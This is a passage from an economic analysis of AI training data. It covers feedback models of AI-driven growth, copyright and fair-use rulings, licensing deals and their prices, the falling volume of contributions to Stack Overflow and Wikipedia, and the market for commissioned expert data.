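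The conclusion is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But Epoch AI attributes much of that tenfold gain to better data. So whether the loop can sustain itself depends on whether AI systems can produce better data as well as better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues also include a loop in which more capable AI raises output, and higher output brings more data. They assume that data accumulates in proportion to output, so the strength of this loop equals the data elasticity. With the value of 0.06 that Jones and Tonetti preferred in 2020, the loop adds 0.06 to a total that has to exceed 1, so data generated as a by-product of economic activity contributes little. Models that write and check their own training tasks could contribute more, but nobody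 has measured that elasticity.

Any acceleration might be limited to tasks that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. A lack of data could hold back broad capabilities while mathematics and programming advance quickly.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, examine what happens when some tasks remain hard to automate. They treat tasks as weak links, meaning that an abundance of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

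(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive work, at a third of the economy, would raise it by just under a fifth. These figures depend heavily on σ, since at 0.75 the same cognitive work would more than triple output. They also leave out any gain from moving the displaced workers to the remaining tasks.

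If machines could eventually do all but 5% of tasks, output would rise about 3.6-fold and then grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining 5%. Jones and Tonetti's examples of these remaining tasks include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Training data for such work is hard to generate because someone has to record the work in person and no program can grade the result.

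In their full model, machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. The strength of the feedback is

Φ = λ/(1−φ) × (θ_L + s_K/(1−s_K) × θ_K)

Here λ is the exponent on research effort and φ is the exponent on existing ideas. A 1% increase in ideas raises the productivity of workers by θ_L percent and that of machines by θ_K percent, and s_K is capital's long-run share of income. With λ at 1, φ at −2, θ_L at 0.5, θ_K at 4.13 and s_K at 0.36, Φ is 0.95. Growth would then rise extremely slowly, and by 2060 incomes would be 13% higher than on the present trend. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, θ_K would be 9.96 and Φ would be 2.06. Income would then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needed people.

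In Romer's model, growth is steady with a constant population only if Φ is exactly 1, and nothing in the model makes it equal 1. The estimates above and below 1 are also rough. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and had ChatGPT estimate which tasks industries had automated in each period, a step they describe as "heroic".

In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as automation spreads quickly enough. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones also thinks an acceleration is distinctly possible, but expects the large gains only once machines can do the vast majority of the remaining tasks. They therefore disagree largely about how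 fast automation will reach those tasks.

Underprovision also does more harm when the feedback is stronger. When Φ is below 1, the weak-links model implies that spending 1% more on research eventually raises income per person by Φ/(1−Φ) percent. That is 1% if Φ is 0.5 and 19% if Φ is 0.95, although the larger gain would take a very long time to arrive. If developers don't make a dataset that would have been useful in research, because competitors would copy what the developers' models learned from it, the loss is likewise small when feedback is weak and many times larger when Φ is close to 1.

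## Who can be kept from using training data, and its price, 2023–2026

Learning from a model's answers is only one way to get at data that somebody else paid for. A newspaper's articles can also reach a developer through a crawler, an old archive or a company that resells scraped pages. How well an owner can prevent this depends on the kind of data:

| Kind of data | What keeps others out | How they still get it |
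|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Requests to crawlers, technical blocks, copyright | Old copies, resellers, crawlers that ignore requests |
| Paywalled archives | Logins, contracts, copyright | Paywall workarounds, pirated copies |
| Private records | Secrecy, encryption, privacy law | Leaks, answers from the owner's models |
| Commissioned work | Secrecy, contracts with experts | Hiring the same experts, answers from the buyer's models |

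### Blocks, contracts and secrecy

A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited about 14,000 websites whose text appears in popular training collections. The owners of the most useful text seem to have objected first. Within a year, robots.txt requests had grown to cover about 5% of the text in C4, a cleaned-up extract from Common Crawl, and 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sites. Terms of service restricted the crawling of 45% of C4.

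A crawler can ignore robots.txt, so some sites also use software that blocks crawlers. Since July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Scrapers keep trying, and *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) cites a 185% rise in scraping in one year. The figure comes from DataDome, which sells protection against bots, and it measures traffic rather than how much text the scrapers took.

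Blocking crawlers does not remove text that developers already have. A newspaper that blocks every crawler today withholds its future articles, but its older ones may be in Common Crawl's archive and on many laboratories' servers. The newspaper's bargaining position improves as those copies age. News loses value much faster than writing about food, so a news site gains more from blocking than a recipe site does.

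Contracts have a different weakness because they bind only the people who agree to them. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms of service did not stop Bright Data, a seller of scraped data, from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. A paywall helps because readers have to accept the terms before they see anything, but one successful workaround is enough to make a copy. According to Pachal, documents unsealed in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft show that when a researcher described getting around the paper's paywall, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied "ah nice".

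Companies such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily scrape the web and resell what they find to AI developers, advertising agencies and investment firms. Pachal cites an estimate that this business is worth about $1 billion, very little of which reaches the newsrooms that wrote the text. The resellers have no better claim to the text than anyone else. They can charge because collecting, cleaning and delivering it uses servers and staff, which are rival inputs, and customers would rather pay for that work than do it themselves.

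Private records are the easiest to protect, since the owner never has to show them to anyone. Trade-secret law adds a penalty for theft, but it doesn't stop a rival from gathering similar records from its own cars or patients. Commissioned work is nearly as easy to keep secret, but the owner can't stop the expert who produced it from doing similar work for others. A chemist who has written 200 exam questions for one laboratory can write 200 similar ones for another, because the contract covers the questions and not the chemist's skill.

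### Fair use in the United States

Copyright protects the words of a text but not the facts in it. US law also permits copying without permission if it counts as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to allow a "transformative" use, which serves a different purpose from the original.

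In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training AI models on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. Ehsan's *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed that September to pay authors and publishers about $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, or roughly $3,000 a work. Euronews' *Anthropic to pay €1.3bn in biggest copyright settlement on record* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest to date in a copyright case. It covered past claims and did not license future training.

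Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour because the authors had not produced enough evidence that Meta's models hurt the market for their books. Chhabria thought that authors with better evidence could win, especially if machine-written books were flooding their market. Neither ruling settled whether AI training is fair use in general, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out. In May of that year, the US Copyright Office had also concluded that some training might be fair use and some might not.

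On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on material that included headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Headnotes are short summaries that editors write to go with court decisions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross's use was not fair use, since Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor". TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court as calling the use "minimally transformative at best". The court stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning almost immediately.

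Under these rulings, the owner of a text may be able to stop one use of it and not another. Thomson Reuters can sue a rival that trains a search tool on its headnotes, but a developer might be free, under Alsup's reasoning, to train a general chatbot on the same headnotes. Patents in Romer's model are similarly limited, since they cover production but not research.

Thomson Reuters refused Ross's request for a licence, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Jones and Tonetti's model predicts such a refusal from a firm that fears creative destruction. But Ross still got the headnotes by paying a contractor for training material that included them.

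Judges disagree about whether lost licence fees count as harm to the market. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count them. The trial judge's February 2025 ruling in the Ross case did count lost opportunities to license training data, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*. The argument easily becomes circular, because developers buy licences partly for fear of losing in court, and rights holders then cite those licences in court as evidence that a market exists.

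The same dispute is at issue in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. In late October 2026, the parties were still contesting OpenAI's request for a ruling without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told the court that "robust licensing markets" for AI training already exist. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that training is fair use. The US Justice Department agrees with the technology companies about training, but Pachal reports that it conceded that an output which reconstructs and spreads an original work may not be transformative.

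### The European opt-out

The EU has an explicit rule instead of a case-by-case test. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right. Owners of online material can reserve it with a machine-readable notice. Article 3 gives research organisations and institutions such as libraries an exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting the notices that owners post under Article 4.

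The exception has limits even where nobody has opted out. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that the exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce.

A publisher can therefore withhold its text from commercial developers in the EU at almost no cost, while in the United States it may have to sue to find out whether it can. But a right to refuse does not by itself bring in money. If a blogger's posts are worth 10 cents to each of 50 developers, the blogger could collect at most $5, which is less than the cost of negotiating a single contract. A blogger who opts out in the hope of being paid will probably earn nothing, and the developers will go without the posts. For small owners, opting out can easily lead to underuse without improving provision.

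### What data sells for

Buyers and sellers rarely publish their terms. The most systematic list is in the August 2026 version of Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who compiled it from company filings, announcements and press reports. Both work at Open Data Labs, a company that builds systems for people to pool and sell their own data, so they have an interest in showing that data is valuable and that its creators are underpaid. They distinguish five pricing methods:

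| Method | What the buyer pays for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit | Each book, song, image or minute | $5,000 a book, €0.30–€2 a song, $1–$4 a minute of video |
| Aggregate licensing | Access to an archive or feed for a fixed time | News Corp and OpenAI, over $250 million for five years; Reddit and Google, about $60 million a year |
| Service-based | Labelling, cleaning or checking | Scale AI |
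| Commissioning | New data made to order | Mercor |
| Open commons | Nothing | Common Crawl, the Protein Data Bank |

They also count the implicit exchange of data for free services, which would make six.

Company documents support some of these figures better than others. Reddit's prospectus of February 2024 reports data-licensing contracts with all its customers worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years, which is consistent with about $60 million a year from Google. News Corp's own announcement gave no price. The $250 million figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns and which reported that the deal could be worth that much, including credits for OpenAI's products. For the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list about $10 million from Microsoft, but that was only a first payment. Informa, the parent company of Taylor & Francis,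 told investors to expect about $75 million from AI deals in 2024.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that only 7 of 24 major deals pay the original creators and that the other 17 pay only intermediaries, but their table doesn't quite support this. It lists eight deals as paying creators, including Anthropic's court settlement, and nine as not paying them. The other seven are unclear, partial, variable or not applicable. Some entries, such as Meta's $14.3 billion purchase of 49% of Scale AI, are not data licences. The general pattern still seems right. Reddit's users get none of Google's money, whereas HarperCollins splits its $5,000 a book equally with the author. Journalists at Le Monde receive 25% of its AI revenue because their union had the power to demand it.

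### What sets the price

A developer that wants an archive can license it, copy it without permission, or do without. Let m be what the archive would add to the developer's profits, c the cost of copying it, q the chance that a court orders the developer to pay damages, and F the amount of those damages. The most the developer will pay for a licence is

the smaller of m and (c + q × F)

Suppose the archive would add $40 million in value for the developer, copying it costs $1 million, and the damages for copying it without a licence would be $100 million. If the developer sees a 10% chance of losing in court, it will pay at most $11 million for a licence. At 50%, it will pay up to $40 million. A court ruling can therefore nearly quadruple the price without changing the archive or what models learn from it.

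The seller's minimum may be very low, because the archive is nonrival and delivering one more copy costs almost nothing. If the risk is 10% and the two sides settle midway between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum, the price is about $5.5 million for data that would add $40 million. A low price is therefore weak evidence that data is worth little. Under the scaling laws, though, m is often small for a developer that already has trillions of tokens.

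Suppose buying and scanning a printed book costs $30. If every court followed Alsup, a developer could legally train on the scan, and a $5,000 licence would cost more than 160 times as much. HarperCollins agreed its deal in 2024, before that ruling, when the legal risk was less clear. A licence can also include clean files and permission to use the book in other countries. But the price is hard to explain by what one more book adds to a model. If a book has about 100,000 tokens, licensing 10 trillion tokens at $5,000 a book would cost $500 billion. Developers can pay such prices only because they license a small part of their text and get most of the rest free.

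The $3,000 a work in Anthropic's settlement is an even poorer measure of the value of books for training. US law sets damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The settlement covered about 480,000 works, so Anthropic could have faced damages of $360 million to $72 billion, with a forgotten manual counting as much as a bestseller.

A licence can also settle past claims, so its price may exceed the future value of the data. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement. Outsiders cannot tell how much of such a payment is for access to the data and how much is for settling the claims.

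### Exclusive deals are rare

There is little evidence that exclusivity raises the price of training data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas claim that it does and give News Corp's deal with OpenAI as the example, but that is the only licence in their table marked as exclusive. The other two exclusive entries are corporate takeovers or stakes, in which the buyer got staff and software as well as data. Davies (2026) notes in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that News Corp has since signed a three-year deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, so whatever exclusivity OpenAI bought did not keep News Corp's content from a competitor for five years.

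It makes sense that publishers seldom sell exclusive rights. Suppose a dataset is worth $10 million to each of five laboratories, and the seller can charge each of them $5 million, for a total of $25 million. A single laboratory would have to pay more than $25 million for exclusive rights, which would be worthwhile only if keeping the data from its competitors were worth more than $15 million on top of the $10 million it gains from using the data.

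Publishers lose little by supplying several AI laboratories, because they do not usually compete with them in building models. Laboratories compete with one another, as Thomson Reuters and Ross did. Usage records, commissioned work and the data of companies that sell a similar product are therefore more likely to be hoarded than newspaper archives. Published deals leave out most of these cases, because a company that keeps its data to itself has no deal to announce.

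### From payment for training to payment for answers

By late 2026, more of the money was going to text that AI products look up while answering a question. Rob Kelly, a former seller of magazine content, has logged 99 licensing deals. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and Kelly now finds that training is the emphasis in 40 to 50% of deals. Comparing these figures exaggerates the change, because a deal can include training without emphasising it, but reports of individual deals also suggest a shift from training to lookup.

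One reason is legal uncertainty. Pachal argues that nobody wants to build a payment system for something a court might declare free within months. Another reason is that a publisher can withhold fresh news much more effectively than its archive. A model trained in the spring has no data on who won a November election, and its developer needs the result that night.

Anthropic's first reported payment to a digital news publisher fits this pattern. On November 4, 2026, Adweek reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic had licensed data from the Associated Press for its chatbot to use on the night of the US midterm elections. Ehsan describes it as polling data, while IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, describes live election results. Neither company disclosed the deal's price or length, and Ehsan notes that the report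 does not mention the agency's archive. Anthropic had previously maintained that fair use covered its use of publishers' content. IT之家 adds that some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers to force it to negotiate, and that Claude's answers about current events got worse.

Copyright does little to protect vote counts, since they are facts. In 1918 the US Supreme Court stopped a competitor from copying the Associated Press's fresh news, but later courts have narrowed that rule. The agency's control comes mostly from having the numbers first. A rival could collect them too, but it would have to build its own network of people before election night. The payment therefore shows that a fast, reliable feed is valuable, but it can't be used to estimate what the same numbers would add to a training set a year later, when anyone could get them free.

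Answers also take readers away from publishers' sites, which training may not do. If a reader who gets the news from a chatbot would otherwise have visited a newspaper's site and brought in 2 cents of advertising, the newspaper will want at least 2 cents for supplying that answer. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote in one of the documents Pachal describes that the company's products "are largely substitutive, period". Payments for answers may therefore partly compensate for lost readers, and higher payments don't necessarily mean that the text has become more useful to AI systems.

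Some buyers pay a flat fee. People Inc., a magazine publisher, described its deal with Meta as "all-you-can-eat", Davies reports. The company named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors to $52.7 million of licensing and other revenue in one quarter, but did not say how much came from Meta. Other buyers pay for what they use, as Amazon does under its deal with Reach, the owner of the Mirror and the Express. A flat fee gives the buyer no reason to ration use, which is an advantage when the good is nonrival. A charge of 2 cents an answer would discourage Meta from using an article in an answer worth only 1 cent. But charging by use gives better evidence of how often the text is helpful and lets a small developer buy a little.

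Yahoo became the first buyer under a collective licence in November 2026, according to Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. Publishers' payments depend on how much content the AI product uses and whether it credits them. Suppose a credited, displayed answer counts four times as much as a silent check of a fact, a ratio invented for this example. If one publisher supplies 100,000 of each answer and another supplies 100,000 checks, a $900,000 pool gives $750,000 to the first and $150,000 to the second:

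- first publisher: $900,000 × (4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 1) = $750,000
- second publisher: $900,000 × 1 / (4 + 1 + 1) = $150,000

This rule divides money but does not measure value. A check that users never see could prevent a serious error and be worth more to Yahoo than a displayed paragraph.

Collective licensing saves on negotiation. 1,000 publishers and 20 developers would need 20,000 separate contracts, but only 1,020 if they all dealt with one organisation. But it also gives interchangeable suppliers more bargaining power. Pachal relays the observation that one good enchilada recipe is enough for an AI, so a recipe site that holds out alone will earn almost nothing, while all recipe sites together could ask for much more. The price might then be too high for a new developer. American music publishers have long sold blanket licences like this, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to treat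 them as automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because they save on negotiation. In AI, most of the benefits have yet to arrive. Kelly said that, as far as he knew, publishers working with ProRata, another company that promises to share revenue with them, had not yet received any money.

### Inspecting data without giving it away

Arrow's paradox is more severe for data than for inventions in one respect, because a buyer who opens a dataset can copy it perfectly in minutes, while reproducing an invention after hearing about it may still take months. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox and expect it to drive sellers of good data out of the market.

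Sampling solves much of this problem when a dataset consists of many similar records. If a buyer picks 1,000 of a million labelled images at random and finds that 10% of the labels are wrong, the error rate in the whole set is very likely between 8% and 12%. The seller has given away only a thousandth of the data. The buyer can also check how much of the sample it already owns, which matters as much as accuracy to a developer with a large collection. The buyer has to choose the sample, because the seller would show only its best records.

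Sampling fails when a dataset's value lies in a few records. If ten of the million images show a rare tumour and nobody else has images of it, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of the ten. Showing the buyer those ten would give away most of what the buyer wants.

The seller could instead let the buyer train a small model on the seller's computers and take away only its test score. This protects the data but may expose the buyer's training methods, and a small model's score imperfectly predicts how much the data would improve a large one. Some licences already limit where the buyer can use the data. For example, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that Wiley, a scientific publisher, supplies its content for use in a controlled environment.

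Feeds are easier to sell than finished datasets because a developer can judge next month's Reddit data by last month's and stop paying if the quality falls. Commissioning also avoids the paradox, because the buyer signs the contract before the data exists. But a buyer that pays experts by the hour risks paying for useless work.

A buyer cannot tell by inspecting a dataset whether the seller has the right to sell it. A collection of photographs looks the same whether or not the photographers agreed to its use. The buyer can ask the seller to cover any damages, but a small broker is unlikely to be able to pay a claim of $100 million. This favours large publishers and established intermediaries, even when a smaller seller has better data.

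Oderinwale and Kazlauskas hope that standards will do for data what official grades did for grain in the nineteenth century, when grading let merchants trade wheat without looking into every sack. An independent inspector could similarly certify a dataset's error rate, its age and the permissions behind it. Certification would make data easier to trade, but it would not produce a single market price. A bushel of a given grade is worth about the same to every miller, while a dataset can be worth millions to one laboratory and nothing to another that already has a copy.

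## Is too little training data being made? 2023–2026

Buyers can inspect and certify a dataset only after somebody has paid to produce it. According to a condition the economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1954, a nonrival good is worth producing when its total benefit to all users exceeds its cost. Five laboratories can train on one dataset, so the total includes the benefit to each of them, whereas each buyer of bread needs a separate loaf and can compare its price with their own benefit.

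Suppose a dataset costs $10 million to make and is worth $3 million to each of five laboratories, and none of them gains by taking customers from the others. The total benefit is $15 million, so the dataset is worth making. But a laboratory that paid for it alone would lose $7 million.

The laboratories could share the purchase, each paying $2 million and gaining $1 million. Any one of them would do better if the other four paid $2.5 million each and it got a free copy. The laboratories can prevent this by excluding anyone who does not pay, but then a start-up that would gain only $500,000 from the data would not get it.

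A data company could instead make the dataset and sell it to all five laboratories for $2.5 million each. But it would bargain from a weak position because it would have already spent the $10 million. If each laboratory negotiates the price down to $1.5 million, the company takes in $7.5 million and loses $2.5 million, so it will want signed contracts before it starts making the dataset.

A government could cover that $2.5 million. It could also pay one laboratory $7 million to make the dataset, but if the laboratory kept the data to itself, society would spend $10 million for a $3 million benefit. A subsidy for a nonrival good can therefore waste money unless the recipient has to share it.

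### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

People who write on public websites usually get nothing from AI developers. They write because they need an answer, want a reputation or like to help, and chatbots can weaken those motives. The best-studied case is Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with four similar sites. Two were about mathematics, which early ChatGPT did badly, and two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable.

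Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Relative to the comparison sites, activity was down 25% by the end of that period and 15% on average. If ChatGPT also reduced posting on the comparison sites, the true effect was larger. An earlier version of the study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), implies a fall of about 11% in questions alone, but that estimate was not statistically significant.

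Posts on Stack Overflow were already declining before late 2022, from about 110,000 a week in 2016, and a comparison with other sites cannot rule out that a problem specific to Stack Overflow happened to worsen at that time. Still, two findings point to AI as a cause. Posts fell most for popular languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had the most training data. *Beyond Code* (2025) also reports that Burtch and colleagues found a drop in questions on Stack Overflow but not on Reddit, where people also go to socialize.

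The number of questions posted on Stack Overflow each month has continued to fall, from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*.

How much this matters for training depends on which questions have disappeared. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions. Advanced questions rose from 15% of the total to 53.8% three years after ChatGPT's release, while basic ones fell from about a third to 6.7%. Developers already have plenty of easy answers, so losing more of them would do little harm. But the total has shrunk, so a larger share can still mean fewer advanced questions. If two fifths of the weekly posts in 2022 were questions, the site was then getting roughly 15,000 advanced questions a month, about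 ten times as many as all the questions it got in July 2026.

Han and colleagues also conclude that nearly all of the fall in easy questions happened in subjects with plenty of existing data, but their numbers support this only weakly. After ChatGPT, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions fell by 0.13 percentage points in the most common subjects and by 0.11 in the rarest. The estimate for the rarest subjects was not statistically significant, but it is nearly as large.

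Programmers still have questions, but many now ask a chatbot. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that once-public reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers cannot count it. *Coding Alone?* describes a related change on GitHub, a software site where developers' output has become less closely tied to their part in public reviews and discussions. For training data, this replaces an open record with a closed one. OpenAI may learn from a conversation whether its chatbot's suggested fix worked, but a university or a rival laboratory cannot. Such data is underused because it exists but outsiders have no access to it. There is also a loss of production, since other programmers who have already solved the problem no longer write answers to these questions.

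### Wikipedia's longer decline

The effect of chatbots is harder to find on Wikipedia. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) reports no significant change in the number of editors for most languages. Five languages did show a change, but ChatGPT wasn't available in three of them.

Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked at individual articles instead. They had GPT-3.5 write its own versions of recent, popular articles, and separated the articles it matched closely from those it matched badly. Among articles up to six months old, monthly views of the close matches fell by about 29,000 relative to the others after ChatGPT's release. Monthly edits also fell by about seven relative to the others, though this could be chance. The gap opened mainly because activity on the other articles rose, while activity on the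 close matches hardly changed.

Activity on English Wikipedia was declining long before ChatGPT. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) found that monthly article edits had fallen by about 55% from their peak around 2007, and the number of active editors by about 69%. It found no lasting change after ChatGPT in how discussion and policy pages fared relative to articles. Because articles are the benchmark, this comparison cannot show whether AI led people to write fewer of them.

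Wikipedia has lost readers. Pew Research Center cites a Wikimedia Foundation report from October 2025 that human page views fell roughly 8% in a year, and The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports that visits fell 23% between 2022 and 2025. The Signpost's writer blames younger people's habits more than AI. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, the foundation fears that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors, which would take years to show up in the editing figures.

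AI also reduces the effort of contributing. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites research in which language models made complex Wikipedia tasks easier, but editors still had to check the results, and newcomers often lacked the experience to do so. In March 2026, English Wikipedia decided to block AI-written content.

### Could shared knowledge collapse?

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how a decline in contributions to shared knowledge might cause further decline. An engineer who tracks down a rare software bug repairs one system and adds a little to what all engineers know, but gets paid only for the repair. If an AI agent offers a good fix, the engineer puts in less effort and adds less to that shared knowledge. Effort then becomes even less worthwhile, because in the model facts about one's own case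 are useless without general knowledge.

General knowledge goes out of date in the same way as the forecasts in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model:

next stock = 1 / (1/(stock + contributions) + s²)

Here s² measures how much the world changes from one period to the next. With s² at 0.1, contributions of 5 per period keep the stock of knowledge at 5. If contributions dropped to 2 and stayed there, the stock would settle at about 3.6. A 60% fall in contributions would therefore reduce the stock by 28%, a serious loss but not a collapse. The stock can reach zero only if contributions keep falling as knowledge falls.

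Whether knowledge collapses therefore depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. In the model, effort e reduces a person's payoff by e^α/α, where α sets how steeply that loss rises with effort. Close to collapse, a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by about 1/(α−1) percent. Zero knowledge is a stable outcome only if α is below 1.25, which means effort falls by more than 4% for every 1% fall in its reward. That is a very strong response, and as Kallel and El Louadi note, Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate it. Curiosity and professional duty might keep many people working at hard problems even when an agent offers an answer.

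Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model by Acemoglu and colleagues replaces each generation all at once, leaving no older people to teach the young. The basic version of the model also assumes that AI itself adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let synthetic data add to it, some general knowledge remains even in the worst outcome.

A policy summary from the MIT Stone Center uses the model to support drastic measures: a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The model also supports a much safer policy, better pooling of what people learn, which always raises welfare in the model however strongly people respond to AI.

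### A growing market for commissioned work

Paid production of training data, by contrast, has grown. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, which supplies data written and graded by people, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024, ahead of Scale AI's $870 million. Investors valued Mercor at $2 billion in February 2025 and at $10 billion that October.

This growth shows that laboratories gain enough from expert data to pay for a lot of it, but not that they buy everything that would pass Samuelson's test. A laboratory will order a $10 million dataset worth $11 million to itself and skip one that costs the same but is worth $3 million to each of five laboratories. Data on minor languages and rarely used programming languages may often be of the second kind. Han and colleagues cite research showing that language models do worse in both because they have too little data to train on.

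Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, argue that demand for such work will never disappear. They count grading, auditing and the handling of unusual cases as well as the production of training data. All this builds a stock of AI capability, which loses a fraction δ of its value each year as tools, standards and customers' needs change. In the long run, the share of all labour that goes to this work is

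s = γδ / (γδ + (1−α)(r + δ))

where γ is the percentage by which output rises when the capability stock grows by 1%, α is now capital's share of income, and r is the interest rate. If γ is 0.05, δ is 0.15, α is 0.35 and r is 0.04, the share is 5.7%. Ansari and colleagues drew the inputs at random from ranges they considered plausible and got an average of 5.85%. In the United States, that would be about nine million people. Mercor's $450 million a year would pay 4,500 people $100,000 each.

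The estimate depends mostly on γ, which they assumed. Doubling γ raises the share from 5.7% to 10.8%, while doubling the depreciation rate raises it only to 6.4%. The conclusion that the work lasts forever follows from another assumption, that only people can renew the stock. If models learned to write and grade their own tasks reliably, capability could keep going out of date without anyone hiring people to restore it. Ansari founded micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

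Ansari and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, because other firms benefit from nonrival data without paying for it. This spillover would give society a reason to want more of the work, but would lead the market to provide less. In the basic model, workers receive the full value of what they add, so 5.7% is already the efficient share. Perfect competition could not finance that share, because paying all workers and owners of capital their marginal product would take 103.9% of output, which is the problem Romer identified. If employers could capture only half the value of the work and paid accordingly, the share would drop to 2.9%.

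### Paying for the same data twice

Secrecy makes laboratories likely to pay for the same data and keeps outsiders from measuring how often they do. If five laboratories each order a set of physics problems, the later sets still add something, since different physicists write different problems, but diminishing returns make the fifth set worth much less than the first.

A supplier could sell one dataset to all five laboratories, as publishers do with their archives. But a laboratory that commissions data also wants to hide its plans. Competing laboratories had been willing to share Scale AI as a supplier, but after Meta agreed to buy 49% of it in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google, then its largest customer, planned to take its business elsewhere.

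The industry can therefore spend too much on training data and still produce too little of it. It may pay five times for data on popular subjects while nobody pays for a dataset that would help each laboratory only a little.

### What the text would cost to write

A popular argument that data is undervalued is based on the labour needed to produce it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of hiring people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed a writing speed of 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time for thought, and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries.

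At those rates, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* about $86,000. Britannica's publisher actually spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing. Even on these low assumptions, the text for every model would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run, and for GPT-4 it would have cost 300 times as much. The method puts the cost of 10 trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion words, at $16 billion. At Britannica's real cost per word, the same text would cost $6 trillion.

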